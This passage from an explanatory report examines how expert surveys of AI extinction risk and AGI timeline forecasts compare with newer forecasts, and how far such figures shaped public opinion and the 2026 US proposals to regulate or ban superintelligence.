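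People who hear a longer argument can change their estimates considerably. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of a Harvard audience taken before and after a talk and discussion about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. None of the self-described experts raised their estimates, and 20% lowered them.

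Legislators who are new to AI might respond like the newcomers at Harvard, but that audience had chosen to attend, and the study had no control group. The participants also heard arguments and asked questions, which is very different from reading a percentage in a report. Agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose only from 93% to 96%, partly because almost everyone already agreed.

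*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) addresses the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. It tested how different accounts of AI's dangers affected people's concerns, using three online experiments. More than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain took part, according to DIZH, a digitalisation programme run by universities in Zurich. Participants remained highly concerned about current problems even after reading dramatic warnings. A government could therefore mention the survey's risk figures without making the public care less about deepfakes or discrimination, but the figures wouldn't necessarily win support for a new law.

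None of these experiments measured how expert estimates affect policymakers. To do that, researchers could show the survey's figures to a randomly chosen half of a group of legislators or their staff and compare the two halves' views on a bill.

### The ageing of the 2047 forecast

The 2047 forecast was already two years old when the journal article appeared. In the article, Grace and colleagues noted that the median date for human-level AI on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, had fallen from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025.

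Participants in a 2025 forecasting exercise expected human-level AI even sooner, with a median date of 2030 for machines that could beat humans at every cognitive task, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. That definition is easier to meet than HLMI, which also covers physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. The participants' combined forecasts for that year were about right on AI systems' test scores, too low on revenue growth, and too high on public attention to AI.

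However, experts in general do not expect AI much sooner than the survey's respondents did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports answers that its panel gave in April and May 2026. The median expert's date for AGI was 2050, and the median superforecaster's was 2047, the same year as in AI Impacts' 2023 forecast.

The difference in definitions makes the panel look even more cautious. The institute required AGI to outperform a very good professional at 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost of human labour. That standard is easier to meet than HLMI, so machines should reach it first, yet the panel's date for it was three years later.

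The panel's dates also assumed that most of its members would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The median expert gave that assumption an 80% chance. Under that assumption, the median forecast was a 50% chance of agreement by 2050, so the overall chance by 2050 was only about 40%. This figure is rough because it multiplies two medians. The panel might also not agree that AGI existed until some years after it was built.

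The panel may have been too cautious about the near future. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI system would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, more than seven months before that date and before the panel had finished answering, METR reported a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

None of the official assessments and committee reports discussed earlier quotes the 2023 survey's 2047 date. The dates they do quote from surveys come from older ones.

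### The proposals of 2026

The clearest example of experts influencing American politicians came in September 2026, when two Anthropic researchers warned that AI could lead to human extinction. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) reported that a growing number of lawmakers were calling for regulation after these warnings. One House Democrat said that Congress should "act with urgency", according to Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026). The warnings did not involve a survey, and nobody has shown that the 2023 survey led to a similar change in Congress.

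The size of the estimate cannot explain the difference. *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026) reported Evan Hubinger's estimate of over 10% for the next decade, but half of the people who answered the survey's question about loss of control had also given at least 10%, though with no time limit. Hubinger's warning was about the near future, came from inside a leading AI company and followed a colleague's resignation. It was also much easier to turn into a news story than the answers of 661 anonymous researchers.

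Other warnings did not include a percentage. Paul Christiano had earlier defended the survey against the charge that worried researchers were much more likely to reply. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

On 23 September, two weeks after the warnings, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a new Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that there were also calls from both industry and government to pause the most advanced development. The timing suggests that the warnings helped,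 but Sanders was already interested in the subject and may have wanted such a bill anyway.

In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies had made a more modest request. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. The statement contains no survey figure. Its main reason was that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, which might then speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results.

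The 2023 survey had asked about this possibility. Respondents read an argument that AI systems doing nearly all research and development could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Grace and colleagues report that the median respondent gave the argument an "even chance" of being broadly correct. The employees could have cited this result, but it concerned a hypothetical future after HLMI, and by July 2026 they could point to what their own companies expected to happen soon.

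That is still expert opinion, even if it comes from people with better access. Some signatories added evidence from tests. The computer scientist Dawn Song, for example, cited two evaluations showing that AI agents could discover and exploit vulnerabilities in real software. Such tests show what AI systems can already do, but the employees also needed a forecast to argue that governments should prepare for faster progress.

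Events made that forecast more persuasive. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin attributes the sudden alarm over self-improving AI to a series of incidents as well as researchers' warnings. He also thinks companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

In the newer survey reported by Sandle, most researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. It came out in November, too late to have prompted the employees' request or the bill from Sanders and Casar.
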